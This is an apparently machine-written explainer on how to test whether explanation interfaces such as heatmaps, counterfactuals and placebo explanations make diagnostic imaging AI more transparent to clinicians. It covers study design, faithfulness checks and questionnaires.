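# Measuring whether explanation interfaces make AI-assisted diagnosis more transparent to clinicians

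## What explanation interfaces show and what transparency means to a clinician

Diagnostic AI systems take a medical image and return a prediction, such as the probability that a chest radiograph shows pneumonia. Radiologists increasingly use them to read mammograms, detect lung nodules and flag bleeding inside the skull, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for practising radiologists. Most of these systems are deep neural networks, which compute their predictions using a very large number of learned numerical weights. A clinician cannot tell from the weights why one image got a high score and another a low one. Many developers therefore add an explanation interface, the part of the tool that shows the clinician why the model gave its output.

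Explanation interfaces are meant to make the system seem less opaque and, separately, to help clinicians use it better. A coloured overlay can give a radiologist a strong sense of having seen how the tool works, but the radiologist may still be unable to say which patients it will get wrong.

### One chest radiograph and seven ways to explain a prediction

In this invented example, a man has a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that lets the lung collapse. A surgeon puts in a chest drain, a plastic tube, with its tip near the top of the left chest. The next morning, a radiologist has to decide from a new X-ray whether any air remains. Diagnostic software resizes the X-ray, standardises its pixel values and passes it through a neural network, which returns "pneumothorax, 91%".

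Several radiologists described the same reading order to Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), whose *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* is an interview study about chest X-ray software. They read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, open the AI output and then go back to the film to compare. The radiologist in the illustration does the same. She sees a thin rim of air at the top of the left lung, finds that the tool agrees, looks once more and reports a small residual pneumothorax with the drain in place. The report is hers. The tool has contributed a number and, depending on the product, one or more of these displays:

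| Explanation | What the screen would show for this film (illustration) | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A warm-coloured patch over the top of the left chest | Whether the air or the drain tip, both under the patch, raised the score |
| Bounding box | A rectangle around the same area, with the label "pneumothorax" | Why the model marked that area |
| Similar or prototypical case | Another patient's film with a confirmed pneumothorax, beside the new one | Which shared feature makes the two films similar |
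| Counterfactual image | The same film, altered until the prediction flips to "no pneumothorax" | Whether the altered film is realistic |
| Named clinical concepts | "Pleural line: present. Lung markings beyond it: absent." | The influence of anything that nobody defined as a concept, such as the drain |
| Confidence score | "91%" | The reason for the prediction, and how often such predictions are right |
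| Text from a vision-language model | "A thin pleural line at the left apex suggests a small pneumothorax." | Whether the sentence describes the computation behind the prediction |

Heatmaps are the most widely used of these in radiology, and a common way to compute them is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It works backwards from the predicted class to the network's last convolutional layer, a late stage that still keeps a rough map of the image, and estimates how much each area there contributed to the score. The resulting map is coarse, so one patch can cover both a rim of air and a drain tip. Other methods define importance differently. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides patches of the film in many combinations, records how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimates each feature's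 share of the prediction across different combinations of features. Two methods can therefore highlight different parts of the same film, and Durak and colleagues warn clinicians against picking the map that matches their intuition. They also cite a mammography benchmark that checked whether the hottest point of each map fell inside the lesion that experts had marked. Grad-CAM scored 0.41, and two related methods scored 0.30 and 0.35.

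A bounding box gives only a location, and even that is the wrong format for some diseases. One AI expert in the interview study pointed out that COVID-19 changes the overall pattern of the lungs, so there is no single spot to box.

Displays of similar cases differ in whether the comparison is part of the prediction. A retrieval system searches an archive for earlier films that resemble the new one. A prototype-based model learns typical examples of each diagnosis during training and makes its prediction by scoring how closely a new film resembles them. Counterfactual software changes the film as little as it can until the prediction flips. For the invented patient, this could be the most revealing display. If the altered image has lost the rim of air but kept the drain, the model was probably using the air. If it has lost the drain but kept the air, the radiologist has good reason to suspect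 that the model is using the drain, which is the wrong cue. Both inferences depend on the software producing a realistic film.

Concept-based methods start from terms that radiologists already use. In the best-known one, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), developers collect images that contain a concept, say a visible pleural line, and a control set without it. They pass both sets through the network and fit a linear classifier that separates them in the network's internal feature space. The classifier's boundary defines a direction, the concept activation vector. The developers then check, for each case of a diagnosis, whether a small step in that direction raises the model's score:

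TCAV score = cases in which the concept raises the score ÷ all cases tested

A score of 0.8 for "pleural line" would mean that the concept raised the prediction in 80% of the cases, so the score describes the model over many patients. A list for one patient, like the one in the table, needs a model that predicts both the concepts and the diagnosis.

A confidence score is hardly an explanation, although clinicians often count it as one. It indicates how strongly the model favours a prediction, and it can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Uncertainty estimates such as Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles address reliability more directly, but they don't give a reason for the prediction either. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times with different parts switched off and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Deep ensembles compare the results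 of several separately trained models.

Vision-language models, which generate text from images, give the most readable explanations and perhaps the most misleading. Durak and colleagues caution that the fluent rationale may be a rationalisation after the fact. They recommend that evaluators separately check whether it is clinically useful, factually accurate, grounded in the image and faithful to the process that produced the prediction.

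### Transparency, understanding, trust and reliance

Researchers use a handful of terms for what happens between the clinician and the tool. They sound alike, and each needs its own measure.

- Perceived transparency is how far a clinician feels able to see how the system reaches its outputs, as the clinician reports it.
- Perceived understanding is how well a clinician believes he or she understands the model's decisions.
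- Actual understanding is how well a clinician does on a test of knowledge about the model. One such test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts what the model will output for a case before seeing the output.
- Trust is a clinician's attitude that he or she can depend on the system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire.
- Reliance is what the clinician does with the system's advice: follows it, changes it or rejects it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong.
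- Faithfulness belongs to the explanation and not to the clinician. It is how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the model's output.

Suppose that the invented tool was trained on films in which most patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain, and that it now responds mainly to drains. Durak and colleagues report that real pneumothorax models have relied on the drains that doctors use to treat the condition. This reliance makes a model appear more accurate than it is, and the cue fails when no drain is present.

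After some months with the tool, the radiologist has seen a warm patch over the upper chest on nearly every positive film. On a questionnaire, she agrees that she can see how the tool reaches its outputs, which is perceived transparency, and that she understands its decisions, which is perceived understanding. She also rates it as highly dependable, so her trust is high. An investigator then shows her a film with an untreated pneumothorax and no drain, and asks what the tool will output. She predicts a high score, but the tool returns 8%. She makes the same mistake on most films of this kind, so her actual understanding of when the tool fails is poor. Later, the emergency department sends such a film. The tool marks nothing and she reports no pneumothorax, which is over-reliance. If she had overruled the tool, her reliance on that film would have been appropriate, even though she would have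 understood the model no better. Trust is also distinct from reliance. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong follow earlier research on automation in holding that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

A heatmap is faithful if it shows what drove the model's score. A map centred on the drain would have been faithful, and its oddness should have alarmed her. A map centred on the rim of air while the drain drove the score would have been plausible, meaning that it agreed with clinical expectation, but unfaithful. Durak and colleagues consider this second case more worrying, because a clinician cannot tell such a map from a faithful one by looking. Researchers can test for faithfulness, for example by randomising the model's weights and checking whether the map changes, but formal checks of any sort of explanation used to be rare. A systematic review cited by Durak and colleagues counted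 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of these, 179 included an explanation method, and one used a formal measure of its quality.

### What radiologists say they want

Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts, mainly in Thailand, for 20 to 30 minutes each. The radiologists had four years' experience with AI support for chest X-rays, used it daily and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. The two groups largely agreed that a transparent tool shows its reasoning and its limits in a form radiologists can work with. They did not ask to see the algorithm. A radiologist with 24 years in the specialty said, "You don't need to understand deep algorithms, just where the answers come from."

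Radiologists thought heatmaps and confidence levels were the most essential features, though one of them cared little about the confidence level. Another said that the heatmap raised his confidence "because I can see what it saw", which describes perceived transparency. An AI expert in the same study cautioned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heatmap marks the right place.

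Besides the location of a finding, some radiologists asked for the reason behind it, the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and the range of findings on which the tool does well or badly. None of the seven displays in the table shows that range. Radiologists said they learn through use where the tool often errs, and recheck those findings. The recurring false alarms they mentioned included nipple shadows and heart monitor leads. They disliked crowded screens, and many wanted to read the film before switching on the AI output. Both groups described accuracy as the foundation of trust and transparency as a help.

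These views come from experienced daily users who had no common interface or example output in front of them. Each radiologist spoke from memory about systems they had used, so two who praised "the heatmap" may have been thinking of different heatmaps.

Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 residents from hospitals in one metropolitan area, across several kinds of imaging. Forty-two of the 46 called explainability a necessary precondition of trust. Yet most participants also said that a model without explainability could still find a place in their workflow if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. When they ranked what they look at in a model's output, they put task performance first, confidence second and the quality of the explanation third.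 These answers are compatible only if clinicians will work with tools they do not fully trust, or if "precondition" was a stronger word than they meant.

Participants also chose the elements that make a model explainable to them. Predictions based on relevant image features were chosen by 86% of the senior radiologists and 70% of the residents, and heatmaps by 79% and 65%. Counterfactual explanations came last, at 33% overall, even though such an image could reveal a lot about a model that has learned the wrong cue. The two groups differed most on standardised scoring systems such as BI-RADS, which radiologists use to classify breast findings. These were chosen by 86% of the senior radiologists and none of the residents. Seniors made up only 30% of the sample, or about 14 people, so 86% is about 12 people. The gap between these small groups may reflect experience or how the residents understood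 the option.

Ketabi and colleagues asked participants what they would do if the model contradicted their own diagnosis. Sixteen residents and 10 senior radiologists said they would analyse its explanation, and only three people said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. Participants were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do poorly.

Both studies record what clinicians want from explanations. Neither had clinicians read films with and without an explanation, so neither can establish whether a heatmap makes a tool more transparent to the clinicians who ask for one or improves their decisions. Testing these effects requires a reader study, in which several clinicians interpret the same set of cases under controlled conditions. The study also needs an AI-only condition, in which clinicians see the model's prediction without an explanation.

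### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act comes close to the interviewed radiologists' idea of transparency. *Article 13* requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The deployer of a diagnostic tool would typically be a hospital. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect it and, where applicable, give information that helps explain the output. *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires developers to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically.

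Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Medical devices stay in that group, as the industry association MedTech Europe acknowledged in May 2026 after lobbying for a different outcome. Most systems on the market before that date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may limit some requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 14, where sector laws give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

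Neither article requires proof that users understand, or a test with clinicians. Both concern what the design and the instructions make possible. A manufacturer may have duties to test users under other parts of the Act or under medical-device law. The 2026 amendment is more explicit about a related duty, AI literacy. Providers and deployers must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

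In June 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British regulator MHRA issued joint principles, set out in the MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024). The FDA's announcement, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes effective transparency as giving everyone who may interact with the device information that could affect risks and patient outcomes. According to Durak and colleagues, this information covers intended use, performance, limitations, characteristics of the data, monitoring after release and, where appropriate, how the model works. The principles are nonbinding, so they cannot require manufacturers to show that radiologists have understood this information.

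## Choosing the conditions to compare

A manufacturer that wants to show that a display makes its tool more transparent has to begin with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The interface increases transparency" is too loose. It leaves open who the users are, what they are doing, which display they see, what they would otherwise have seen and what anyone would measure. For the invented pneumothorax tool, a testable version might read:

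*Radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumothorax will report higher perceived transparency when they see the tool's prediction with a heatmap than when they see the prediction alone.*

This version of the claim specifies the users, the task, the interface, the comparison and the outcome. A study that confirmed it would not show that emergency doctors feel the same about the heatmap, or that radiologists who have seen the heatmap can tell when the tool will fail.

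Few developers test such claims. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 387 original studies of explainable AI for ultrasound and found an evaluation of the explanations in 17. In another 280, they could identify an explanation but no evaluation of it. They worked mostly from abstracts and database records, so they may have missed some evaluations.

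### What each comparison can isolate

Researchers get the comparison wrong more often than any other part of the claim, because with several choices that look reasonable, they end up answering a different question from the one they asked.

| Comparison | What a difference would reflect | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only against no AI | The prediction | Anything about the explanation |
| AI with explanation against no AI | The whole tool | Whether the prediction or the explanation made the difference |
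| AI with explanation against AI-only | The addition of an explanation | Whether its content mattered, or just its presence |
| AI with explanation against AI with a placebo explanation | The content of the explanation | Whether that content is faithful to the model |
| One type of explanation against another | The choice of type | Whether either type is better than none |

A no-AI condition is a useful baseline for accuracy and reading time, but not for perceived transparency, because readers cannot rate the transparency of a tool they have not used. The AI-only condition is the natural baseline for that outcome.

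The conditions should also differ in only one respect. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. They worked first without AI, then with the model's prediction and confidence, and then with added boxes around the regions that counted most towards the prediction. For the task with boxes, the researchers warned the ophthalmologists that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, because the model also drew boxes on healthy eyes it had misclassified. This sensible warning also reminded them that the model raises false alarms, so a difference between the two AI tasks could come from the boxes, the warning or both. The researchers could have avoided this problem by giving the same reminder in both tasks.

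### How much of a gain belongs to the explanation

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) shows what researchers miss when they leave out the AI-only condition. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons across Canada (21 residents, 2 fellows and 12 attending surgeons). Each had to decide from MRI scans whether a patient's glioma was a glioblastoma (grade IV) or a grade II or III tumour, a distinction that helps surgeons plan treatment.

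The online survey contained 25 scans, in a different random order for each participant. Jin and colleagues chose them so that the model's error rate matched its rate on the full test set, and it was right on 22 of the 25. The neurosurgeon first graded each scan unaided, then saw the model's prediction and could revise the grade. The neurosurgeon then saw a colour map of the regions that had influenced the prediction and gave a final grade.

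| Condition | Mean accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% | |
| With the prediction (AI-only) | 87.7% | +5.2 points (p = 0.002) |
| With the prediction and the colour map | 88.5% | +0.8 points (p = 0.35) |

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians used an explainable AI system (p = 0.0004). More than five of those six percentage points were already present when clinicians saw the AI's prediction without the explanatory colour map. If the study had left out that prediction-only condition, readers could easily have credited the explanation with the whole gain.

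Counting individual decisions also shows a larger gain from the prediction than from the colour map. After seeing the prediction, participants changed 44 of 759 grades, always to agree with the model. Thirty-six of these changes were correct and eight were incorrect, a net gain of 28 correct decisions. After seeing the colour map, they changed another 13 grades, nine correctly and four incorrectly, a net gain of five. As a share of all decisions, the gain from the prediction is 3.7 percentage points. It is 5.2 points in the published averages, which give every participant equal weight, including six who dropped out, three of them after two scans. The gain from the map is small whether decisions or participants are weighted equally.

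The colour map may still have had some effect. A p-value of 0.35 does not establish that the true difference is zero, and Jin and colleagues had based the sample size on the effect of the prediction. Their sequence also put the map at a disadvantage, because each neurosurgeon had already committed to a grade twice before seeing it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have anchored on those earlier judgements, and suggest that future studies compare showing the explanation first with showing the prediction first. No radiologists enrolled, so the result may not apply to the doctors who specialise in reading such scans.

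The study has an AI-only condition for accuracy but not for trust. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' average trust was 5.3 before they knew anything about the model, 6.7 after they saw its performance figures, and 6.6 after all 25 scans. By the last rating everyone had seen both predictions and colour maps, so we can't tell how much they would have trusted the predictions alone. The maps might have raised trust while the model's visible mistakes lowered it. A study of perceived transparency would have the same problem if participants answered its questions only at the end.

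### Placebo explanations

Even a well-controlled comparison with the AI-only condition can't rule out that clinicians may rate a tool as more transparent simply because it gives a reason, whatever the reason is. Researchers can test for this by including a placebo explanation, which looks informative but carries no information about the model.

The idea comes from *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), which borrowed it from an older psychology experiment at a library photocopier. Researchers asked people at the copier to let them go first. When the researchers wanted to copy only a few pages, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 93% if they were given the empty reason that the researchers had to make copies, and 94% if they were told that the researchers were in a rush.

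Eiband and colleagues gave 30 lay people with an IT background a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebo text, such as a request to enter age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The remaining ten read that the algorithm used these details to work out calorie needs and other values, and saw how certain the system was.

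| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Placebo | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Trust was stronger with the real explanation, with six people agreeing strongly compared with three in the placebo group. The empty text did at least as well on perceived understanding. Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues report the numbers only descriptively. The mock-up also had no working algorithm, so even the "real" text described a system that did not exist. Their argument for a placebo baseline still holds, because without one researchers cannot attribute an effect to the content of an explanation.

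A placebo explanation does not always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers, with help from an AI. Some received bogus explanations that sounded plausible but did not reflect the model. Fewer people in this group followed the AI than in the group without explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) used an image-classification task outside medicine and found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An unconvincing placebo could therefore make the real explanation look good by comparison. Researchers should check in a pilot that clinicians find the placebo about as plausible as the real explanation.

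For the invented chest X-ray tool, a text placebo could be the sentence "The model found image features that it associates with pneumothorax", shown on every positive film. A placebo heatmap is more awkward, but it could be the same soft patch over the upper chest on every positive film, regardless of what drove the score. A patch placed by hand over the rim of air would be unsuitable because, although it carries no information about the model, it would show the radiologist where to look, and accuracy might rise for that reason alone. A false heatmap also deceives its readers, so it should be used only in experiments on archived films, and participants should be told about the deception afterwards.

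### Who sees which condition, and when

Once researchers have chosen the conditions, they have to assign readers to them. In a between-reader design, each clinician works in only one condition. Skill varies widely between clinicians, so chance differences between the groups can hide a modest effect or look like one. In a within-reader design, every clinician works in every condition, and researchers compare each clinician's results across conditions. This removes much of the variation, but by the second condition the clinician has had practice, may be tired and may remember the films.

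A crossover design is a within-reader design in which different groups of readers take the conditions in different orders. Assigning equal numbers of readers to each order is called counterbalancing. With two conditions, half the readers start with the AI-only condition and half with the explanation. With three conditions, there are six possible orders. Three are enough for each condition to appear once in each position, but all six are needed for each condition to directly follow each of the others equally often.

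Counterbalancing cancels the effect of practice or tiredness if it is the same for both groups. It does not necessarily cancel carry-over, which is whatever a reader takes from one condition into the next. For two conditions, the difference between a reader's score with the explanation and without it works out as follows:

AI-only first: explanation effect + session effect + carry-over from AI-only

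Explanation first: explanation effect − session effect − carry-over from the explanation

Average of the groups: explanation effect + ½ × (carry-over from AI-only − carry-over from the explanation)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a heatmap raises perceived transparency by 0.6 points on a questionnaire and that all ratings drift up by 0.2 in the second session. Suppose also that radiologists who have already seen heatmaps rate the tool 0.4 higher when they later use it without them, because they remember which areas the heatmaps tended to highlight. Radiologists who start in the AI-only condition then rate the tool 0.8 higher with heatmaps, while the others rate it the same in both conditions. The average difference is 0.4, so the study underestimates the real effect by a third.

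The usual remedy is a washout, a gap between sessions that gives readers time to forget the cases. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), pathologists searched the same 48 images for dividing cells twice, without AI between February and April 2023 and with AI in July and August. They probably remembered few of the images by the second session. But everyone worked without AI first, so the measured effect of the AI also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the sessions.

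Participants also drop out during long gaps. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), which used recordings of brain activity rather than medical images, had two stages two weeks apart. Ten people completed the first stage and eight returned for the second. All seven who answered the final survey felt their own ability had improved after the stage with interpretable AI, and three felt it had improved after the stage without it. If they were right, a washout would be the wrong remedy for carryover between stages, because a newly learned skill should last longer than two weeks.

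Researchers can avoid the memory problem by using a different set of films in each condition. They then need to rotate the sets so that each appears equally often in every condition, since an easy set could otherwise make one condition look better. Even with rotation, readers carry what they have learned about the model into later conditions. A radiologist who has worked out from heatmaps that a tool responds to chest drains will still know it in the AI-only condition. This knowledge is part of what researchers want to measure when they assess perceived transparency and actual understanding, so a between-reader comparison is safer for these outcomes, even though it needs more readers. A crossover study can approximate one if researchers measure the outcomes after the first session and compare the groups then.

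### Five conditions in one fixed order

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, ran a breast cancer experiment in which every participant saw the conditions in the same order. The 28 participants were 17 radiologists, 5 oncologists and 6 clinicians in other roles, such as breast surgery. Each classified ten images as healthy, benign or malignant without AI, then completed four more blocks of ten, each with more information than the one before: the AI's label, the label with probabilities, an added outline of the tumour's location, and finally an outline divided into areas of high and low confidence. Rezaeian and colleagues trained the tool on 780 ultrasound images, and it reached 81% accuracy, although they call the images in the experiment mammograms.

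The table gives estimates from their statistical model. Ratings are on five-point scales, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the label-only block.

| Display | Images already read | Accuracy | Trust | Understandability | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 10 | 73.6% | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.04 |
| Label and probabilities | 20 | 74.1% | 2.98 | 2.89 | 2.72* |
| Added tumour location | 30 | 66.3%* | 3.09 | 3.07 | 3.00 |
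| Added confidence areas | 40 | 66.8%* | 2.89 | 2.72* | 2.79* |

In the block with confidence areas, participants also spent significantly longer on each image and agreed with the AI slightly less. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that more explanation does not always improve trust or performance, and that the plain label was the best of the four designs overall. They warn designers that the harm from explanations may outweigh the benefits.

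As the second column of the table shows, every increase in explanation coincided with ten more images of work. Tiredness could have lowered accuracy in the later blocks, while practice could have raised it and made the harm from the displays look smaller than it was. If the later images were harder, the resulting drop in accuracy would also look like an effect of explanation. No statistical adjustment can separate these causes, because nobody saw the tumour location early or the plain label late. Rezaeian and colleagues do not list order, fatigue or learning among the study's limitations.

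Accuracy held level when the probabilities appeared, fell by about eight points when the location appeared, and then held level again. Fatigue that built up steadily should produce a steady decline, so a misleading outline explains this pattern somewhat better than fatigue does. Harder images in the last two blocks would explain it equally well, and a drop of eight points is less than one image in ten.

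Accuracy was significantly higher with every version of the AI than in the unaided block, but this comparison also has a problem because the answer formats differed. Participants chose a diagnosis when unaided, but with AI they rated their agreement with its suggestion, and any rating above neutral counted as the AI's diagnosis. If the tool was right on 81% of the study images, a participant who always agreed with it would have scored 81% without looking at the images.

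A better version of the experiment would start each group of clinicians on a different display, rotate the sets of images, and ask for a diagnosis in the same way throughout. No clinician would need to read more images.

### Checking faithfulness before recruiting readers

These precautions all concern the clinicians. They are wasted if the explanation has little to do with the model, because any rise in perceived transparency would then be an illusion. Faithfulness to the model is also easier to test than clinicians' perceptions, since it requires a computer but no radiologists. Yet of the 17 ultrasound studies in which Shi and colleagues found an evaluation, only four had tested faithfulness or stability numerically.

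The classic check for saliency maps, the family to which most heatmaps belong, is the parameter-randomisation test. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that everything a network has learned sits in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when the weights do. They illustrate the idea with a model that has two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

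A simple explanation of this model is its pair of weights (w₁, w₂), which give the sensitivity of the output to each input. If the weights are 3 and 1, the first input matters more. If someone replaces them with random values, say 0.2 and 2, any explanation that describes the model must change too.

For a real network, the tester computes the map for an image, replaces the trained weights with random ones and computes the map again. The tester can randomise the layers cumulatively, from the output back towards the input, or randomise one layer at a time and leave the others trained. The tester then measures the similarity between the old and new maps, for example with a rank correlation, which is near 1 if both maps rank the regions in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A high correlation means the method has failed the test, typically because it is tracing outlines in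 the image, as an edge detector would. On a chest X-ray, such a map could follow the lung border closely even though a network that has learned nothing would produce the same map.

According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found this insensitivity in guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM with finer detail. They also proposed a companion test: retraining the network on images with shuffled labels and checking whether the maps change.

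Later results depend on the method and the model. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* applied the test to networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the retina. The correlations were at most about 0.25, so the researchers kept all of their methods. They compared average values for large sectors of the image rather than single pixels. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports a clear failure on veterinary images. Randomising the last block of the network changed the predicted disease in between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the maps from the LeGrad method stayed almost the same, with correlations above 0.93. The maps did change when the researchers randomised the whole network, so partial and full tests can give different results.

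Passing is only a minimum, because a map can depend on the weights and still give a poor account of which regions drove a particular prediction. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* therefore adds deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highlighted pixels and record whether the output changes. Jin and colleagues used a similar check to choose their colour map. They removed regions from the scans in the order a method ranked them, most important first, and measured how much faster the model's accuracy fell than with random removal. They chose SmoothGrad, which scored highest of 16 methods but still fell some way short of being faithful, at 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1.

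A study from intensive care suggests that researchers can't rely on clinicians to spot bad explanations. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australia about a tool that uses medical records, not images, to predict up to eight hours ahead that a patient will deteriorate. The clinicians looked at two patients for whom the prediction was correct, each with two explanations, produced by different methods, that listed the three factors that had supposedly contributed most. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while none of the other method's factors did. For the other patient, both methods included that vital sign but ranked it differently.

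These conflicts did not trouble the clinicians much as long as the prediction was accurate. They pointed out that different evidence often leads doctors to the same conclusion. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". Twelve of the 14 clinicians linked trust to agreement with their own view of the patient. That is a sensible way to respond to an alarm but a poor way to detect an unfaithful explanation, because clinicians would trust the list that sounds right. Even a list that matches the vital sign behind the alarm may be unfaithful.

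Rahman and colleagues used interviews and a desktop prototype, so they recorded what clinicians said about conflicting explanations, not what clinicians would do on a ward. The study also used only correct predictions. Clinicians might be less relaxed about conflicting explanations if they did not know whether the alert was right.

### Model outputs or explanations drawn by experts

Researchers can avoid unfaithful maps by having experts make the explanations, as Prinster and colleagues did. They can then make every explanation equally clear, pair right and wrong advice with displays of the same quality, and compare a box against a written rationale without worrying that one algorithm worked better than another.

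The drawback of using explanations drawn by an expert is that they don't describe a model. A radiologist who outlines a tumour is explaining the tumour. Clinicians may then report that they can see how the system reaches its outputs when they have seen only how a colleague would reach them. For perceived transparency, the expert's outline is close to a placebo, though a medically useful one. Researchers can't test actual understanding unless the study also includes a real model whose behaviour clinicians can learn to predict.

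Expert drawings are also tidier than the explanations clinicians get in practice. Jin and colleagues' participants complained that the colour maps highlighted areas outside the tumour and marked only parts of its edge, with no explanation. On average, they rated the match between the maps and their own judgement at 6.1 out of 10, and one map for a correct prediction scored 3.1. The model's users would have had to interpret that map, which an expert would not have drawn.

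Expert-made explanations suit an early study of which formats clinicians can use. If clinicians can't use a format even when the explanation is clear and medically correct, there is little point in building an algorithm to produce it. To support a claim about a particular tool, a study should show clinicians that tool's own outputs, including the poor ones, in roughly the proportions they will see in practice.

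## Measuring perceived transparency and trust with questionnaires

Even a study with well-chosen conditions must measure how transparent the tool seemed in each one. Researchers can only do this by asking the clinicians, and a careless question can produce the answer the researchers hoped for.

Most research teams write their own questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 peer-reviewed studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI model. Its literature search dates from May 2024. Of the included studies, 27 used medical images. Understanding was the most common outcome (33 studies), followed by trust (about 30). Almost no team reused questions from an earlier study, so two teams that both report a rise in trust may have measured different things.

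### What the published scales measure

A published scale makes results easier to compare if it measures the right thing. Respondents judge an explanation on some of the main scales and the whole system on others.

| Scale | What it measures | Items and response points | People or setting | Usable in the AI-only condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (Hoffman and colleagues) | Satisfaction with an explanation, including its detail and usefulness | 8 items, 5 points; shorter versions exist | Explainable AI in general; later used with neurosurgeons | No |
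| Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale (SIPA) | How transparent, understandable and predictable a system seems | 9 items, 6 points | Students and online participants in a 2026 study | Yes |
| System Causability Scale (Holzinger and colleagues) | Whether explanations help users understand causes in their own work | 10 items, 5 points | Medical AI | No |
| Trust in Automation Scale (Jian and colleagues) | Trust and distrust | 12 items, 7 points | Automation in general | Yes |
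| Trust in Automation questionnaire (Körber) | Trust, and beliefs that feed it, such as reliability and predictability | 19 items, 5 points | Automated driving | Yes |
| TrAAIT (trust and acceptance of AI technology) | Clinicians' trust in an AI application and willingness to use it | 20 items, 5 points | Clinicians using AI for communication and note-writing | Yes |

SIPA comes closest to measuring perceived transparency. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used it with students who played a cooperative card game with an AI and with online participants who used a chatbot. The answers were consistent across items, but neither group resembles radiologists reading films. SIPA also covers more than transparency, including predictability. After a month of use, a radiologist may feel able to predict a tool's output without being able to see how the tool reaches it.

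Körber's questionnaire has a similar problem because it includes items on whether the respondent could understand why things happened. If a heatmap made the tool seem easier to understand, the total over all 19 items would rise even if the clinician depended on the tool no more than before. Researchers who use this questionnaire should report its parts separately. TrAAIT has the advantage of a clinical sample, but dictation software makes different mistakes from software that reads X-rays, and clinicians notice them in different ways.

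New scales continue to appear. The 2026 teamwork paper used SIPA only to check two scales of its own, which measure how cooperative an AI partner seems and how far people feel that they and the AI are a team. The researchers tested both scales with 94 students, 182 online participants and 133 drivers of electric cars. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a scale that measures how predictable people find a system. It could be useful alongside a test of whether clinicians can actually predict the tool's output.

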